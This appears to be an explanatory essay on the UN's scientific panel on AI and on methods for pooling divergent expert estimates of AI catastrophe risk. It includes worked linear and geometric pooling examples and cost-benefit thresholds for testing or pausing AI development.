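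The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes a plan for the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people after an open call. More than 2,600 candidates came forward. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, reviewed them, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Only about one candidate in 65 got through, so most of the selection happened before the Assembly voted.

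Minkara (2026) explains that members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, but serve in a personal capacity. The list of nominees balanced regions and sexes, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026). The US and Germany each had two nominees, although American companies build most of the leading models.

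Such a broad membership makes it hard for any one company, country or school of thought to control the panel. It also means the panel has fewer specialists in any one danger, because its 40 members have to cover all of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. On a question such as whether safety tests can detect deception, most members may have to defer to a few colleagues.

The panel's annual summary is supposed to inform policy without telling governments what to do. The panel's co-chairs hear governments' views up to twice a year, which gives governments a chance to object. But a panel member who disagrees with the other 39 would need space in the report to say so.

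The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, AP (2026) reported. Paraguay also voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* (2026) explains that the US thought the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. That objection concerns who should oversee AI, and would apply however well qualified the 40 members were. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, which is a complaint about expertise and independence. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not vote against one member without opposing the other 39.

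## Combining groups that disagree

A scientific panel can simply report that its members disagree, but a minister with a bill to sign still has to decide. If superforecasters, AI researchers and safety specialists give different probabilities, the minister can pool them (combine them into one by a fixed rule) or look for a decision that doesn't depend on a single probability.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, hold that no single rule for combining opinions suits every purpose. They imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Someone might pool those figures to brief a politician, to check the group's accuracy later or to make a decision on the group's behalf, and each purpose may call for a different rule.

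### Five ways to handle the disagreement

The simplest approach is to follow one group and ignore the rest. This works if that group already knows everything useful that the others know. It failed with the space shuttle, where anyone who trusted NASA's managers over its engineers would have accepted a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Weighting every group equally assumes they are equally likely to be right. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss David Christensen's case of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 each. If the friends are equally good at arithmetic, the philosopher Adam Elga argues, each should give their own answer only a 50% chance of being right. In Lackey's counterexample, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and the right response is to stop treating him as an equal rather than to doubt the sum. Under equal weighting, a group's influence also depends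 on who draws up the list. Among three groups, splitting AI researchers into academics and industry staff would raise their combined share from a third to a half.

An outsider could instead weight each group by its competence on each part of the question. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, worked out the mathematics of pooling opinions on the basic claims first and deriving the rest from them. Suppose AI researchers see a 50% chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, or 10% overall. Political scientists say 10% and 60%, or 6% overall. Combining the researchers' answer on the technology with the political scientists' answer on the consequences gives 30%, although neither group puts the overall risk above 10%.

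The 30% may be the best estimate if each group was wrong only about the part it knew least. But the political scientists may have said 60% because they think companies would build such a machine only after governments had stopped cooperating. If so, their 60% shouldn't be combined with the researchers' 50%, and the 30% is too high.

Weighting experts by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, requires a record of how well they answered questions similar to the disputed one. In the 2022 tournament, scoring would have favoured the specialists on AI questions and the superforecasters on green technology questions. Whoever picks the test questions therefore strongly influences the weights.

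The last option is to report the range without pooling. This assumes that the reader can act on a range, which isn't true if the right decision is different at each end. One extreme opinion can also make the range too wide to be useful. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. A range of group medians is too narrow, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

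### A worked example

Three published medians show how much the result depends on the rule, although the questions behind them differed. The last median comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

| Group | Median | Date | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 |
| AI researchers | 10% | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline |
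| Safety leaders | 25% | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 |

Some of the gap between these figures comes from differences in wording, date and time horizon. The calculations below illustrate the method and are not estimates of the risk.

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, it gives

(0.38% + 10% + 25%) / 3 ≈ 11.8%.

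The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability *p* into odds, p / (1 − p), which here are about 0.0038, 0.111 and 0.333. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives 0.052. Converting that back to a probability, 0.052 / 1.052, gives about 5%.

The geometric mean is less than half the linear pool because it depends on ratios. The safety leaders' odds are three times the AI researchers', but the AI researchers' are 29 times the superforecasters', so the superforecasters pull the result down a long way. If they had said 0.0038% instead, the linear pool would fall only from 11.8% to 11.7%, while the geometric mean would drop to 1.1%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were. That can easily happen with individual answers. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that seven people in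 the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

### Which average to use

Theorists disagree about how to combine experts' probabilities. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List think averaging can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of reaching the truth, while geometric pooling can sometimes be justified as a way of reaching the truth, depending on what information the experts have. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a proof that when everyone starts from the same beliefs, a weighted average that gives every expert some weight can't in general match what an outsider should conclude from hearing the experts' opinions.

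The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool, which averages experts' probabilities, over averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and an outsider can't tell which expert is which even from their answers, the outsider should average the probabilities. The essay also shows that the geometric mean can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%.

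One reader replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person, who is badly confused, puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a good buy. Another reader pointed out that the outlier is sometimes the only person who has looked up the answer, and that nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the outlier is confused or informed.

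Both rules fail when experts have separate evidence. In another of the essay's examples, two experts start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and each ends at 25%. Both rules give 25%, but their combined evidence justifies 10%.

In practice, the geometric mean has often done better than the linear pool. On about 850 settled yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus, its average error score was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the linear pool. A reader of the essay suggested a possible reason. If experts follow the same evidence as it comes in but stop at different times, those who followed it longest usually end up with the most extreme probabilities, and the geometric mean gives extreme answers more influence.

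That reason doesn't apply to the three groups in the table. The most extreme figure, 0.38%, is also the oldest and predates ChatGPT. The linear pool seems easier to defend here, because the groups differ over how the world works and an outsider can't easily tell which view is right. But that is a judgement about this dispute, and someone who thinks the superforecasters had strong reasons for such a low number could reasonably choose the other rule.

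### How much the weights matter

Changing the weights can matter even more than changing the rule.

| Weight on superforecasters / AI researchers / safety leaders | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Equal | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 21.0% | 16.0% |

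Each group's figure also combines its members' answers, and the median is only one way to combine them. Replacing the medians for AI researchers and safety leaders with their means (18.3% and 34%) raises the equal-weight linear pool from 11.8% to 17.6%.

Giving every person one vote weights each group by its size, so the largest group dominates the result. The AI researchers' survey had 1,580 respondents, against 59 safety leaders and roughly 85 superforecasters, so the researchers would have 92% of the votes. If everyone gave their group's median, the linear pool would be 10.04%, almost exactly the researchers' own median. If every safety leader had said 50% instead of 25%, the result would rise only to 10.9%. The researchers would dominate because their surveyors collected thousands of email addresses, which has nothing to do with how much each researcher knows about the risk.

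People who belong to two groups can also be counted twice. Suppose one list has 100 conference authors, another has 50 safety specialists, and 30 people are on both. The specialists all put the risk at 25%, and the other 70 authors all put it at 8%. Combining the lists gives 150 answers with an average of 17.1%. Counting each of the 120 people once gives 15.1%. Organisers who know the names can remove the duplicates, but if the surveys are anonymous, nobody can tell how many people answered both.

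### When the choice of group stops mattering

Both kinds of pool always give a figure between the lowest and highest group estimates. If even the lowest estimate is high enough to justify a measure, the outsider doesn't need to decide how to weight the groups.

A simple way to set the threshold is to compare a measure's cost with the harm it should prevent. The measure is worth taking if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

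Suppose an outsider counts the loss of the human future as 1,000 points of harm. (All the numbers here are invented.) Compulsory testing of new AI models does 0.1 points of harm and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. A long pause in development does 50 points of harm, mostly by delaying benefits, and removes half the risk, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 10%.

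All three groups' estimates are above 0.1%, so testing passes under either rule, however the groups are weighted. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected benefit of testing is almost four times its cost. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would still reject it.

Whether the combined forecast supports the pause depends on the pooling method and the groups' weights. With equal weights, the linear pool of 11.8% supports it and the geometric mean of 5% doesn't. If the superforecasters get a set share of the weight and the AI researchers and safety leaders split the rest equally, the linear pool stays above 10% as long as the superforecasters' share is less than 44%. The geometric mean stays above 10% only if their share is less than 14%.

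Adding a fourth group could also reverse the answer. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave an average 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Including 3% as a fourth estimate lowers the equal-weight linear pool to 9.6%, just below the threshold for the pause.

The threshold depends on values as well as costs. Anyone who considers the loss ten times as bad would need only a 1% risk to support the pause, and the pause would then pass under both rules unless the superforecasters had more than 75% of the weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance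 of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Some ways of weighting experts' opinions are unreasonable. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal criticises people who dismiss safety specialists because many belong to odd subcultures, yet treat Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, as unbiased. Experts' private lives are weak evidence of how accurately they judge the danger, but a large financial interest might affect their judgement.

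### What a pooled number hides

The main objection to pooling is that it discards the experts' reasons. Suppose ten experts all put a risk at 10% because none of them has any idea. In another field, five experts say 0% because they think a machine is impossible to build, and five say 20% because they think it is possible and hard to control. The linear pool is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't show that an outsider could learn a great deal about the second risk by finding out whether the machine is possible.

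When an AI specialist gives a figure of 10%, it could be an actual estimate, but Axios reports that inside AI companies it can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Pooling estimates also leaves out people who refuse to give a number, such as the Nordic researchers who told Svenska Dagbladet that too little is known to make one.

Some of this is avoidable. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts estimates by whether the people who gave them think outside controls on AI would be enough, and flags those who build or fund the systems. A minister could read the pool alongside such a list. Experts can also exchange reasons before anyone combines their answers, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues.

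Hanania argues that there is a more basic problem: outsiders can usually trust a consensus, but this field doesn't have one. Averaging widely scattered answers produces a precise-looking number but no agreement.

One reply is that people can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree that it isn't negligible. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes Katja Grace as telling New Scientist that this shared belief is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk." About three-quarters of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or more, at least ten times the threshold for testing in the example above. Outsiders who ignore the experts still have to use some probability of their own, even if they never write it down. For example, a minister who does nothing because the field is divided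 is acting as if the risk were below the threshold.

These replies work for cheap precautions but not for the pause, where Hanania's objection holds. The experts' numbers can support either decision, so the outcome depends on how they are weighted. Whoever chooses the weights should have to defend them openly.
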